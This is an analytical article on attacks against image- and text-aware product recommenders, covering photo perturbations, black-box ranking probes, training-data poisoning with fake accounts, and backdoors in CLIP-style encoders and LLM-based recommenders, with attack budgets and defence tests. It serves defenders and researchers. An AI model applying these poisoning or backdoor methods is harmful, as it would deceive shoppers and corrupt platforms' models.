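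The insider attack worked best against AlexRank and DVBPR, the two rankers that score an item from its photo alone. VBPR was more resistant, probably because it also uses an item's sales history, which the 1,000 candidates have but the cold item doesn't.

The attacks without inside knowledge often failed on Tradesy.com. Against AlexRank, both the expert and the semantic attack did slightly worse than the item's original photo. The semantic attack also halved the hit rate for DVBPR. Liu and Larson attribute much of this to the grey coat, which seldom reached anyone's top five, so giving another item a vector close to the coat's helped little. The item with the most interactions may not have a look that the model scores highly. An attacker who relies on sales figures can't easily tell whether it does, but a platform can, so it should run its tests with the hooks that its ranker scores highest.

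On Tradesy.com, the insider attack on VBPR was supposed to raise the cold items' average score but lowered it. Their hit rate still rose from 0.0022 to 0.0783, so their scores must have risen for some users while falling for most. An alarm triggered by a jump in an item's average score would have missed this attack.

The hit rates in the table come from strong perturbations, which can leave visible noise. Liu and Larson repeated the test on 100 items with weaker perturbations. At an eighth of the strength, the insider attack on VBPR still reached a hit rate of 0.29 on Amazon Men, compared with 0.36 at full strength, but the hit rate for DVBPR fell from 0.70 to 0.005. Of the two full-strength results, only DVBPR's depends heavily on noise that a shopper might notice. Models with fewer visual dimensions also tended to be easier to manipulate, so a platform that keeps its vectors short to save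 storage may be more vulnerable.

An earlier attack, TAaMR, published by Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra in 2020, targets classification instead of ranking. Many encoders are trained to sort images into classes such as "sandal" or "jersey". TAaMR alters a photo until the encoder assigns it to a class that sells well. Chen and colleagues point out that this does little for a shoe seller if shoes are already the popular class.

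Liu and Larson ran two versions of TAaMR in their own set-up and concluded that their own attacks are the greater threat. That is clearly true of their insider attack but less clear for their expert attack, which the better of the two TAaMR versions beat in three of the six combinations of dataset and ranker. For VBPR on Tradesy.com, TAaMR raised the hit rate by 0.0183 and the expert attack by only 0.0026. Liu and Larson count TAaMR as an insider attack because it uses sales data to find the most popular class. That seems a little strict, since an outsider could probably guess that T-shirts sell well.

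### Probing a ranker from outside

The attacker in the study by Cohen and colleagues can't see the ranker but can upload new versions of a photo and watch how the item's position changes. Black-box attacks like this on image classifiers usually take tens of thousands of queries because the attacker has to work out how each pixel affects the result. Cohen and colleagues needed far fewer because the recommenders they attacked used a public encoder.

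Their method splits the problem in two. Write $X$ for the photo's pixels, $f$ for the feature vector and $s$ for the item's score. By the chain rule,

$$\dfrac{\partial s}{\partial X}=\dfrac{\partial s}{\partial f}\times\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial X}$$

The second factor is how the features respond to the pixels. The attacker can compute it exactly because anyone can download the encoder. Only the first factor, how the score responds to the features, is hidden inside the platform. The encoder in this study turns a photo of 256 × 256 pixels, which has about 197,000 colour values, into 2,048 numbers, so the attacker has far fewer unknowns to work out.

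To see how the probing works, suppose the encoder gives only two features and the hidden ranker computes $3f_1-f_2$. The attacker uploads a slightly changed photo that moves the features by (0.02, 0.01) and sees the score rise by 0.05. A second photo moves them by (0.01, 0.02), and the score rises by 0.01. The attacker solves the two resulting equations for the weights, 3 and −1, and now knows to increase $f_1$ and decrease $f_2$.

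With 2,048 features, an exact solution would take 2,048 uploads for each step. Cohen and colleagues used far fewer and, of the many solutions that fit, chose the one with the smallest weights. This also worked better, because the exact solution fitted the quirks of the test photos too closely and attacks based on it failed.

The main test used 640 image updates per attack. In a variant with only 240 updates, the hit rate was still roughly 0.5. A platform that counts image changes to detect probing should therefore set its limit well below 640.

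Many shops display only an ordered list, without scores. Cohen and colleagues therefore assumed that the scores of near-identical photos are evenly spaced, which let them use an item's rank in place of its score. In the hardest version, the attacker sees only the top 1% of the ranking and uses extra accounts to get the item into view. The table gives top-20 hit rates for VBPR and for DeepStyle, a similar model that also accounts for the item's category.

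| Dataset | Ranker | Full knowledge | Scores visible | Rankings visible | Top 1% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | VBPR | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clothing | DeepStyle | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Electronics | VBPR | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Electronics | DeepStyle | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Hiding the scores makes almost no difference. Hiding most of the ranking helps a good deal on Clothing, but the visible 1% is still about 4,550 products, far more than a shopper would scroll through. The 0.50 for Electronics is strange because the attacker did better with less information, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain it. The partial-ranking attack uses a different procedure, involving an altered copy of the target user's account, which may have helped the attacker.

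These hit rates measure something different from Liu and Larson's, because each attack here targeted one user, whose purchase history the attacker had copied into a fake account. The test covered 100 user-item pairs, so a hit rate of 0.53 means that 53 of the 100 attacks reached the intended user, not that 53% of customers saw the item. When the attacker targeted the general public and saw only partial rankings, one photo got the item to about 1.6% of users, which would be about 2,000 people in the Clothing data.

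Images can also leave a platform open to attack when they barely improve the model's accuracy. Adding images improved accuracy by 23% on Clothing but only 2% on Electronics, yet an attacker with full knowledge still got 60% of the Electronics items into the target user's top 20.

The attacker does need the right encoder, and Cohen and colleagues tested the attack only with an exact copy. Mercari fine-tuned its encoder on its own listings, so an attacker working from the public version would get the second factor somewhat wrong. A platform could measure how much error the attack can tolerate by running it with the public encoder against its private one.

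### Why a bestseller's photo worked in only one study

Cohen and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no calculation. They replaced an item's photo with the photo of the most popular item in its category, or blended a faint copy of that photo into the original. Both versions raised the item by thousands of places on average, but it almost never reached the top of anyone's list. In Liu and Larson's study, pasting in the jeans multiplied the DVBPR hit rate by 18.

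The two studies differ most in the number of competitors. Liu and Larson's item has to reach the top 5 of 1,002, which is the best 0.5%. An item in the Clothing data has to reach the top 20 of 455,412, which is the best 0.004%. An item that outscores 99.8% of the catalogue would come about third among 1,000 items drawn at random, but about 900 products would still be ahead of it in the full catalogue. An item may therefore gain thousands of places and still rank too low for users to see it.

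Liu and Larson used a BPR model to pick candidates that suited each user, which should make them harder to outrank than random items. But the model picked them by purchase history, which DVBPR ignores, so for DVBPR they may be not much harder to outrank than random items. VBPR does use purchase history, and there the pasted jeans raised the hit rate only from 0.0017 to 0.0027. VBPR is also the only ranker that both studies attacked. At a hit rate of 0.0027, a test on 100 user-item pairs would most likely record no hits, so the two studies hardly disagree about VBPR.

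The competition a platform should simulate depends on where it uses images. Mercari's "visually similar items" feature searches the stored vectors directly, so a corrupted photo competes with a very large number of listings. If a platform uses images only in a final ranking step, the item competes only with others on a shortlist, but it has to get onto that shortlist first. Liu and Larson added the item to the shortlist by hand. They argue that platforms would do the same with some new items so that these can collect their first clicks. A platform's own test should measure both how often the item makes the shortlist and how high it then ranks.

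A large catalogue seems to protect against crude edits of this sort, but items with the perturbations that Cohen and colleagues computed still reached the top 20 in the same catalogue of 455,412 items.

### Less visible changes and smaller effects

Chen and colleagues designed their attack, IPDGI, to produce pictures that shoppers wouldn't find suspicious. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The attacker first groups similar-looking photos in the catalogue and takes the most popular item in the product's own group as the hook, the item to move the photo towards. Moving a lipstick photo towards a popular lipstick takes a smaller perturbation than moving it towards a pair of jeans. The attacker mixes the perturbation into the noise from which the generator redraws the photo, and steers the generator to stay close to the original.

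IPDGI produced better images than Liu and Larson's method. Chen and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images statistically and is zero when they match. On the Amazon Beauty dataset, IPDGI scored 14 and Liu and Larson's method scored 115.

The promotion was slight, however, and the victim models never trained on the altered pictures, so the result applies only to scoring. The largest relative gain by far was a 57% rise in VBPR's top-5 hit rate, or about 47 more people per promoted item. VBPR's top-20 hit rate rose only from 0.0670 to 0.0674, or about four more people per promoted item. DVBPR's top-5 hit rate on Amazon Beauty rose from 0.0153 to 0.0171. The second dataset, Amazon Baby, had only six items to promote, so its averages could easily change with a different choice of items.

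Liu and Larson's method did even worse in these tests. It barely changed most hit rates and lowered some, for example from 0.0180 to 0.0160 for VBPR on Amazon Baby. The number of competing items can't explain why Liu and Larson's attack stopped working. Chen and colleagues attribute their generally low figures to ranking every item, but their catalogues contain only 1,480 and 1,009 items, about as many as Liu and Larson's shortlists.

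A better explanation may be that these items weren't cold. Chen and colleagues removed everything with fewer than ten interactions, so VBPR already had purchase data on each promoted item and relied less on its photo. This can't explain the result for DVBPR, which uses only the photo. The choice of hook may matter more there, because the older method moved every product towards the same bestseller, however different the two looked.

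Yang and colleagues' attack, SPAF, transfers the visual style of popular items to the photo of the promoted item. In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran SPAF alongside Liu and Larson's attacks and a new one of their own. Their attacker knows neither the ranker nor the encoder and sees the purchase histories of 10% of users. They promote the ten items with the fewest interactions, again from a shortlist that a BPR model has drawn up.

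Under these conditions, SPAF reached a top-5 hit rate of 0.0024 for VBPR on Amazon Men, or about 80 users per item. It reached 0.0006 for DVBPR and 0.0049 for AMR, a version of VBPR trained to resist altered features. Without inside information, the insider attack reached 0.0003 for DVBPR, compared with the 0.7211 that Liu and Larson had measured. AUV-Fusion, which uses the known purchase histories to guide a diffusion model, had the highest rate for VBPR at 0.0205, or about 700 users per item. SPAF did no worse when the attacker prepared it on Tradesy.com data and used it on Amazon Men, where it reached 0.0029 for VBPR.

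Ling and colleagues call all this poisoning, but they describe no step in which the victim models train on the altered photos. SPAF involves a lot of training, but only of the attacker's own tools. The results therefore appear to show scoring-time manipulation, though they never say so as plainly as Chen and colleagues do.

Their comparison also lacks a hit rate for the original photos, which makes it hard to tell how much the attacks changed. When they sent photos through the diffusion model without any attack signal, the hit rate for VBPR was still 0.0082, more than three times SPAF's. The items may already have had about that hit rate, or redrawing a photo may be enough to move its feature vector. For DVBPR, all four attacks scored between 0.0002 and 0.0011, while Liu and Larson's cold items scored 0.0010 with unaltered photos. The two studies used different items, so the figures aren't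 strictly comparable, but quite possibly none of the attacks promoted anything on DVBPR.

A platform running this kind of test should include the original photo and a harmlessly regenerated copy. Honest sellers now touch up their photos with image generators, so the platform can also use the copy to check whether such edits alone change rankings. If they do, an unusual shift in a feature vector is weak evidence of an attack.

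### Changing the picture and the text together

Recent recommenders often read an item's description as well as its photo, and a seller can usually edit both. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) show in *Band Together* that changing both isn't automatically better. They perturbed the image and text features of rarely bought Amazon products to raise their rank for many users at once. The users who most influenced the image perturbation were largely different from those who most influenced the text perturbation, so the two changes pulled the item in different directions. Targeting just one of these groups gave clearly higher hit rates than targeting all users.

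Xian and colleagues distinguish this attack from poisoning because the model is already trained. They assume full access to the model and change the feature vectors directly. A seller would have to find a picture that produces the desired vector and still looks like the product, and such a picture may not exist. Their results are best read as a worst case, as they intend.

Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), who also wrote VENOMREC, give the attacker much less access in *C3H*. VENOMREC corrupts training data, but in *C3H* the model is fixed. A seller edits the photo and text of one item, never queries the recommender and has no access to its parameters or training data. The main target is VIP5, a recommender built on a multimodal language model. It compresses each photo into a few tokens before comparing items, which loses much of the photo's detail. Guan and colleagues reason that a feature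 will have the most influence if it survives the compression and the text also mentions it.

The seller's software therefore looks for a phrase in the existing description that also matches the photo, using public encoders to estimate which phrase the model will pick up best. It moves that phrase to the front of the text and deletes filler and negative wording, but adds no new words. It also makes small changes to the photo's framing and lighting. Because the same phrase guides the text and photo edits, they should reinforce each other and avoid the conflict that Xian and colleagues found.

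On MicroLens, a dataset of short videos, the top-20 hit rate rose from 0 to about 0.27, averaged over nine items and 1,000 users. That is a large effect for an attacker who knows so little, but the sample of items is small and the test favours the attack. Guan and colleagues picked items that the recommender wasn't already showing prominently, which explains the starting value of zero. Each item also had a guaranteed place among the candidates, as in Liu and Larson's study. The figure covers the text and photo edits together, so it can't be compared with the image-only results.

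Guan and colleagues' theory about compression explains only part of the gain. When the software picked a phrase at random from those that matched the photo, the hit rate still reached about 0.17. Choosing by survival alone, or by agreement between text and photo alone, was no better than random, but using both criteria raised the rate to 0.27. Guan and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the recommender works the way they suppose.

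The random version may be more worrying for a platform because it amounts to putting a true, visible feature of the product first and tidying up the photo, as a seller's guide would recommend. A platform with this type of recommender should measure how far such ordinary edits move an item before it tests anything more elaborate.

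## What a corrupted image does when the model is trained on it

Measuring the effect of poisoning takes longer than measuring scoring-time manipulation, because an engineer has to train one model with the corrupted photo and one without it, then compare what they recommend to honest users. Few researchers have done this with product images. The most thorough attempt is VENOMREC, which Guan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

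The attacker has the same difficulty, because they must choose their data $D'$ before the platform trains on it. This is the two-level problem set out earlier, with success counted only among users outside the attacker's own accounts $U'$:

$$\max_{D'}\ \frac{1}{|U\setminus U'|}\sum_{u\in U\setminus U'} H_{u,i}@k(\Theta^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad \Theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}(\Theta;\,D\cup D'),\quad |U'|\le\rho|U|$$

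Here $\rho$ is the share of accounts the attacker controls. To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the platform's model for every dataset they consider.

VENOMREC replaces the problem with an easier one. The attacker takes the bestsellers in the item's category from a public list, turns each one's picture and text into a single vector with public encoders, and averages the vectors. Call the average $z^{*}$. They then edit the item's text $t$ and image $v$ to bring its own combined vector $\phi(t,v)$ closer to that average:

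$$\min_{t,\,v}\ 1-\cos\big(\phi(t,v),\,z^{*}\big)$$

The platform's parameters don't appear in this formula, so the attacker doesn't need a training run. The attacker hopes that if public encoders represent an item similarly to a bestseller, the platform's model will learn to treat it as one.

### Promoting an item with 39 accounts

The main target is VIP5, the recommender that the same team later attacked without retraining it. Each training example contains a user's history, with text and visual tokens for every item, and the item VIP5 should recommend next. Training updates only the projector between the frozen image encoder and the language model, plus some small added layers called adapters.

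In their test on the Amazon Clothing data, Guan and colleagues let the attacker control about 39 accounts, or 0.1% of the 39,387 users. They chose the item to promote from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. The attacker uses a public model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word and each part of the picture influence one another, to find where an edit should matter most. The attacker alternates between making small changes to the image features and replacing words, and recalculates the weights after each round. The attacker then adds the edited item to the histories of the 39 accounts, alongside bestsellers, and the platform fine-tunes its model on all the data.

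After fine-tuning, the item appeared in the top 20 for 72% of honest test users. Before the attack it had appeared for none. VIP5 put an item that the user had really chosen in the top 20 for only 34% of them, so the promoted item turned up about twice as often as a correct recommendation. The top-20 hit rate was 0.58 on Sports and 0.87 on Toys. (Guan and colleagues tested two prompting set-ups with similar results. These figures come from the one they call few-shot.)

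Much of that exposure is low in the list. On Clothing, the hit rate is 0.26 for the top 10 and 0.12 for the top 5, so most of the users counted as seeing the item would have had to scroll past ten others first.

The top-5 hit rate rose from roughly 0.03 with about 20 accounts to 0.85 with about 276. An attacker who promotes several items with the same accounts mostly divides a fixed amount of exposure among them. One item reached a top-20 hit rate of 0.72, while three reached 0.29 each (0.87 in total) and five reached 0.13 each (0.65 in total).

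### How much the image contributes

Guan and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time. The table gives hit rates on Clothing.

| What the attacker corrupts | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactions only | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.27 |
| Interactions and image | 0.035 | 0.088 | 0.42 |
| Interactions, image and text, edited separately | 0.072 | 0.165 | 0.56 |
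| Interactions, image and text, edited together | 0.116 | 0.260 | 0.72 |

The injected interactions alone account for more than a third of the final top-20 rate but only about an eighth of the top-5 rate, so changing the item's content matters most for reaching the top of the list. Adding the image multiplies the top-5 rate by about 2.5.

Attacks that corrupt only the image did much worse in the main comparison. Liu and Larson's expert attack, which moves a photo's features towards a bestseller's, reached a top-20 hit rate of 0.13 on Clothing and 0.32 on Toys. Guan and colleagues explain this by what they call cross-modal consensus. If the picture suggests a designer handbag but the text still describes a plain one, the text keeps the model's interpretation from changing. When the text changes in the same direction as the picture, it no longer counteracts the attack.

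The explanation is plausible, but the paper's numbers also fit a simpler one. Adding the image to the injected interactions raised the hit rate by 0.15, from 0.27 to 0.42, which is close to the 0.13 that the expert attack achieved by itself. The image part of VENOMREC may be no stronger than the older attack, and may simply start from a higher base. A test with altered images and no injected interactions would help settle this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

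The results for a larger version of VIP5 also fit the consensus explanation badly. On Toys, an attack that only inserted the item at random places in users' histories reached a top-20 hit rate of 0.95, almost the same as VENOMREC's 0.96. The expert attack, which left the text unchanged, still reached 0.89. Perhaps that item was easy to promote. The main experiments promote one item at a time, and Guan and colleagues don't report how much the results would vary with a different item.

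The image and text edits don't seem to have been closely coordinated either. Guan and colleagues measured whether the edits moved the image and text vectors in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The values were all close to zero, at 0.046 on Clothing, 0.084 on Sports and 0.0003 on Toys. The hit rate was highest on Toys, where the value was lowest. Editing image and text together clearly beat editing them separately on Clothing, but a shared direction doesn't seem to be the reason.

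The attack did work in other tests. On DiffMM, a more conventional recommender that also uses pictures and text, VENOMREC reached top-20 hit rates between 0.63 and 0.90. On the short-video dataset MicroLens, where 0.1% of users is 100 accounts, VIP5 recommended the promoted video to nearly every user.

### Edited features and uploaded pictures

VENOMREC's experiments start from feature vectors precomputed with CLIP, a public image encoder. The attack changes those vectors directly, so the experiments don't test an actual image upload. As with Xian and colleagues' attack, a real seller or reviewer would have to find a picture that produces the edited vector.

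The attack can weaken at several points. The attacker may only manage to produce a photo whose features are close to the intended ones, and re-encoding the image may then undo part of the change. If the platform has fine-tuned its encoder, the features will shift again.

Guan and colleagues don't describe, in either the method or the appendix, making an image from the edited features, re-encoding it and reading it again. They do report image-quality scores of 37 to 43, using the same statistical distance between sets of images that Chen and colleagues used, where 0 means that the two sets match. Calculating these scores requires images, so it is unclear what was compared. The attack also limits changes to the features, and a small change in features doesn't guarantee a small change in the photo.

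This also affects the comparison with the older attacks. The appendix describes Liu and Larson's attacks as changing pixels within a limit. If they were run that way in the experiments, they had to produce a real picture, while VENOMREC did not.

The attack is still possible. Liu and Larson altered real photos to bring their feature vectors closer to a chosen one, and some of those photos rose in the rankings of frozen models. VENOMREC would probably also work through uploaded images, but less well than the published figures suggest. A platform could check this by running test images through its own upload process and then fine-tuning a copy of the model on them.

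A test of how corrupted images affect training should control which picture the model uses afterwards to rank the item. Guan and colleagues describe the corrupted content as reviews and photos from compromised users, and a review photo doesn't normally replace the one on the listing. They don't specify whether the final ranking for honest users used the item's original features or the edited ones. If it used the edited ones, part of the 0.72 hit rate comes from changing the model's input at scoring time. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model with the corrupted data and one without, then measuring the hit rate when each ranks the item with its original photo and with its altered one. If the poisoned model's hit rate stays high with the original photo, theрoisoned training data caused it.

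### Three defences that ignore the image

Guan and colleagues tested three defences on the Clothing data, none of which examines the image. The first learns what normal purchase histories look like, from features such as their length and the popularity of the items, and removes accounts that don't fit. It left the top-20 hit rate at 0.72. The second removes punctuation and repeated words from the text, which gave a rate of 0.71. The third deletes rare words and worked best, with the lowest rate, 0.68.

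The account filter had little effect, even though the injected interactions alone had produced a hit rate of 0.27. The 39 accounts evidently looked ordinary enough to pass. The text-tidying defence raised the top-5 hit rate from 0.116 to 0.148. Tidying text shouldn't help an attacker, so this is probably chance variation between training runs. If so, differences of 0.03 in the top-5 column of the ablation mean little.

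Checking whether an item's photo fits its description might catch some of the corrupted items, though the paper didn't test this defence. It reports a "semantic" score of 0.031 for the original Clothing items and 0.003 after the attack, and describes this as a smaller deviation. But its appendix defines the score as the similarity between an item's image and its text. By that definition, image and text agreed less after the attack, and the same happened on Sports and Toys.

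### Purchase histories without fake accounts

AUV-Fusion, the diffusion attack that Ling and colleagues tested, also uses both interaction data and images, but it injects no new interactions. The attacker trains a network to summarise users' tastes from the real purchase histories visible to the attacker, then converts that summary into a change to the photo.

Ling and colleagues apparently never trained the recommenders on the altered photos, so their study isn't evidence of what such training would do. It does give some evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing users' tastes. When the researchers removed the part of the method that matches the picture to those tastes, the top-5 hit rate for VBPR on Amazon Men fell from 0.020 to 0.011.

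The histories needn't come from the platform under attack. An attacker who prepared AUV-Fusion on Tradesy.com data, without any Amazon histories, still reached a rate of 0.019 on Amazon Men. Hiding users' purchases would therefore give a platform little protection against this attack, at least if another shop with similar stock has leaked its own users' purchases. Attacks prepared on Amazon data reached only 0.004 on Tradesy.com, though attacks prepared on Tradesy.com's own data did no better.

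### Poisoning the encoder

The image encoder stays frozen in all the VENOMREC experiments. If a platform fine-tunes its encoder on sellers' photos and titles, as Mercari does, an attacker can poison the encoder too. Researchers have studied this kind of poisoning in image classification and search, but nobody seems to have measured how it changes recommendations.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes an attack on CLIP-style training, which teaches a model to give pictures and their captions similar representations, as Mercari's training does with photos and titles. The attacker adds several copies of an ordinary picture to the training data, each with a different caption that names the same wrong object. The model could fit these pairs by changing its representations of all the captions or its representation of the one picture. Changing the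 picture's representation is easier, so the model mostly learns to do that. With three such pairs among 3 million, the trained model put the picture in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40% of trials.

This attack works without perturbing the image, so re-encoding the image does not prevent it. On a marketplace, the equivalent would be several listings with the same photo and different misleading titles. Rules that require accurate titles therefore protect the image encoder as well as shoppers.

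Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor, which makes the model respond to a chosen mark in any picture. They put a small checkered patch, about 0.5% of the image's area, on 300 different training images and captioned them all with the same type of object. When they added the patch to new pictures, the model classified them as that object about half the time. Two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1 in this model, but this rose to 0.78 when both had the patch. In a shop that recommends products with the nearest image vectors, products with the same small sticker could become "visually similar".

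Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, planted a backdoor in recommenders by adding a text trigger to some items' titles and having fake users choose those items. When the poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data, one recommender picked whichever item carried the trigger in nearly every test. Such a backdoor can outlast the original listing, because any seller who learns the trigger can use it on another product. Ning and colleagues imagine a corrupt employee selling the trigger to merchants. Nobody seems to have tried this attack using a sticker on product photos as the trigger.

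Starting from a trained encoder doesn't prevent poisoning. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022), who are not the team behind SPAF, fine-tuned a public CLIP model for image search. They added 25 aeroplane pictures to the training data, each with five captions about sheep, making up 0.08% of the image-caption pairs. The share of sheep searches that returned an aeroplane in the first ten results rose from about 3% before fine-tuning to 94% after, even though the model hadn't trained on the aeroplane pictures it returned.

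Yang and colleagues also tested the attack with parts of the model frozen. When they froze only the text encoder, the highest-ranked aeroplane image still came third on average in searches for sheep. When they froze only the image encoder, it came between third and fourth, and when they froze both, it came 48th. A platform that fine-tunes only its image encoder would therefore still be exposed.

*Shadowcast* (2024) uses pictures and texts that match to the human eye, so they lack the obvious mismatch of a sheep caption under an aeroplane. A perturbation gives each picture the features of something else. For example, a photo of a leather bag with an accurate caption could have the features of a plastic bag, and the model would learn to associate plastic with the word "leather". In tests by Guan and colleagues, this attack reached a top-20 hit rate of only 0.05 against VIP5 on Clothing but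 0.55 against DiffMM, so its failure against one recommender is weak evidence that it will fail against another.

Later attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must control. In *CBV* (2026), the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset for others to train on and doesn't need to know anything about their models. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data, in which one of two answers about an image is marked as better. It perturbs only the images and leaves all the labels correct. The attacker needs full access to the model before training, which they have if the platform starts from a public model.

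*BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked more than 99.9% of the time against nineteen defences and resists later fine-tuning on clean data. Part of the method changes how the model's weights are trained, which someone who only uploads images can't do, so the paper better describes the risk of downloading an encoder from an unknown source. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) adds that people who deploy a frozen encoder often lack the parameters or clean data needed to check it.

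### Does honest data dilute the poison?

For encoders, the evidence mostly suggests that a large platform is not safer just because it has more honest data to dilute the attacker's. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of patched images at 300 and increased the training set from 50,000 to 3 million examples, the backdoor worked equally well throughout. With 75 patched images, it weakened only once the training set exceeded a million.

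Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same in language models (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

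An attack's success depends on more than the number of poisoned pairs. When Carlini and Terzis tried to make a model misclassify a single image, three poisoned pairs among 3 million worked 40% of the time, but 15 among 15 million worked only 20% of the time. The two datasets differ in other ways, but if only the count mattered, the 15 pairs should have worked more often.

If the count matters most, the way a platform samples its training data is important. Suppose the attacker has $a$ listings among $N$ on the site, and the platform draws $M$ of the $N$ at random. The expected number of poisoned pairs in training is

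$$\mathbb{E}[k] = a\,\frac{M}{N}$$

Mercari drew 1 million pairs from about 853 million listings. The table shows how many Mercari listings an attacker would need to get each experiment's number of poisoned pairs into training. The last column assumes a draw of 10 million pairs instead.

| Poisoned pairs in training | Effect in the experiment | Listings needed if 1 million are drawn | Listings needed if 10 million are drawn |
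|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carlini and Terzis: one picture in the wrong class in 40% of trials | 2,600 | 260 |
| 125 | Yang and colleagues: aeroplanes in 94% of searches for sheep | 107,000 | 10,700 |
| 300 | Carlini and Terzis: a patch that works on half of all pictures | 256,000 | 25,600 |

These figures are rough, since the experiments used other data and trained for different lengths of time. But they suggest that a larger random sample can make a platform less safe, because it includes more of the attacker's listings and the additional honest data may not offset their effect. The formula doesn't apply to Taobao Shangou, which picks many of its training images by sales rather than at random.

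It is not known whether the success of an attack on a recommender depends on the share of users the attacker controls or on the number. VENOMREC's attacker controls 0.1% of users. On Taobao Shangou, which has more than 200 million daily users, an attacker would need more than 200,000 accounts if the share matters, but 39 might be enough if the number matters. Guan and colleagues varied the share on one dataset, but never kept the number of accounts fixed while adding honest users. *IndirectAD* (2025), which uses interactions alone, also states its budget as a share, as low as 0.05%.

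Recommenders may benefit more from dilution. A backdoor relies on a patch or phrase that rarely occurs in clean data, so that data does little to counteract it. Promoting a product means teaching the model that people who buy certain bestsellers also want this product, and millions of genuine purchase histories contain those bestsellers without it. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried every combination of 20 types of object. Linking a caption to pictures of people was hardest, apparently because so many clean pictures contain people. Clean data about the same thing seems to protect a model, but a cold item has very little of it.

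### Retraining

Retraining from scratch removes the poison if the platform has first deleted the corrupted data. If the data is still in the training window, the model learns it again each time. Many platforms instead continue training from the existing weights, and then how long the poison lasts depends on how quickly further training overwrites it.

The poison's effect on Yang and colleagues' model faded quickly when they fine-tuned it on another dataset that contained no poison. After 50 steps, or 6,400 pairs, the share of sheep searches with an aeroplane in the top ten had fallen from 94% to 3%. But with a much larger step size, 47% of searches still returned an aeroplane after five full passes through the data.

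Souly and colleagues saw a much slower decline when they continued training a poisoned language model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different rates, depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. They couldn't explain the pattern.

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their recommender only once, starting from a clean model, so they don't show how long the promotion would last. A platform that relies on daily updates to undo an attack should test this by poisoning a copy of its model, removing the corrupted data, continuing the normal updates and recording the hit rate after each one. The real clicks that the item collected in the meantime would have to stay in the data for the test to be realistic.

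### Effects on other items

As the worked training update showed, poisoning can also promote or demote products the attacker didn't target. VENOMREC's tests report only the promoted item's hit rate and the recommender's overall accuracy, so they don't measure this effect on individual products.

Accuracy changed little on Clothing, where the share of users with a correct recommendation in their top 20 fell from 34.2% to 33.8%, a drop an engineer would easily take for normal variation. On Toys the share fell from 34.6% to 32.0%, which is harder to call negligible, though Guan and colleagues do. Three attacks that injected only interactions lowered the Toys figure by about as much, while the image-only attacks left it unchanged or slightly higher. The drop on Toys therefore probably came from the fake interactions rather than the images.

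An average can also hide severe damage to one category. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the share of ordinary searches with the right picture in the top ten fell from 97.1% to 96.8%, while nearly every search for sheep returned an aeroplane. A platform that compares models before and after retraining should therefore measure each product category separately, and new items separately from old ones. In a category with thousands of products, the average could still hide a few that had lost most of their audience, so the platform would also need to check the largest changes in individual items' hit rates.

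## Which routes an attacker can realistically use

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker had free accounts, unlimited uploads or a copy of the model. On a real platform, attackers have to obtain these themselves, and a seller with a small budget will probably take the cheapest route that works. A platform deciding where to focus its effort therefore needs to compare image attacks with each other and with attacks that use no images.

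The table compares five routes. Its entries describe typical cases, so engineers should first correct them for their own platform. They can then score each cell 0 if an ordinary seller could meet the requirement, 1 if it would take money or patience, and 2 if it would stop nearly everyone. The easiest route is the one whose highest score is lowest, and the total is used only to break ties. The highest score matters most because a single impossible requirement rules out a route, even if its total is low.

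| | Own listing, perturbed image | Own listing, packaging edit | Review images from fake accounts | Tampering with a rival's or shared listing | Fake interactions, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A seller account | A seller account | Buyer accounts, on a platform that trains on reviews | Editing rights, a stolen account or a bribed employee | Buyer accounts, or none if anonymous visits count |
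| Knowledge of the model | The image encoder, plus rankings if probing | Little, though a similar model helps | Public encoders and a bestseller list | None for swapping a photo | Public recommendation lists or some purchase data |
| Accounts | 1, or about 200 to probe for a general audience | 1 | 39 in VENOMREC's main test | 1 with the right permissions | 5 to 10 in a small test, perhaps thousands on a large site |
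| Uploads | 1 if prepared offline, hundreds if probing | 1 if prepared offline | At least 1 per account | 1 | 0 |
| Survival of processing | Often poor | Good, unless rules forbid overlays | Untested | Good for a swapped photo | No image to process |
| Wait for retraining | None, only for a new feature vector | None, only for a new feature vector | Until the next training run | None, only for a new feature vector | A day or two for simple lists, otherwise the next training run |
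| Chance of being noticed | Low for one photo, high for hundreds | Visible, but looks like marketing | Depends on checks of accounts and reviews | High once the owner or shoppers look | Depends on checks of accounts and traffic |

### Probing with five image changes a day

The number of uploads for a perturbed image depends on how the attacker finds the perturbation. The main probing attack by Cohen and colleagues used 640 image updates, in 20 steps that each tested 32 slightly different photos. Suppose a marketplace allows five image changes a day per listing. The attack then takes

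$$\frac{20\times 32}{5}=128\text{ days}$$

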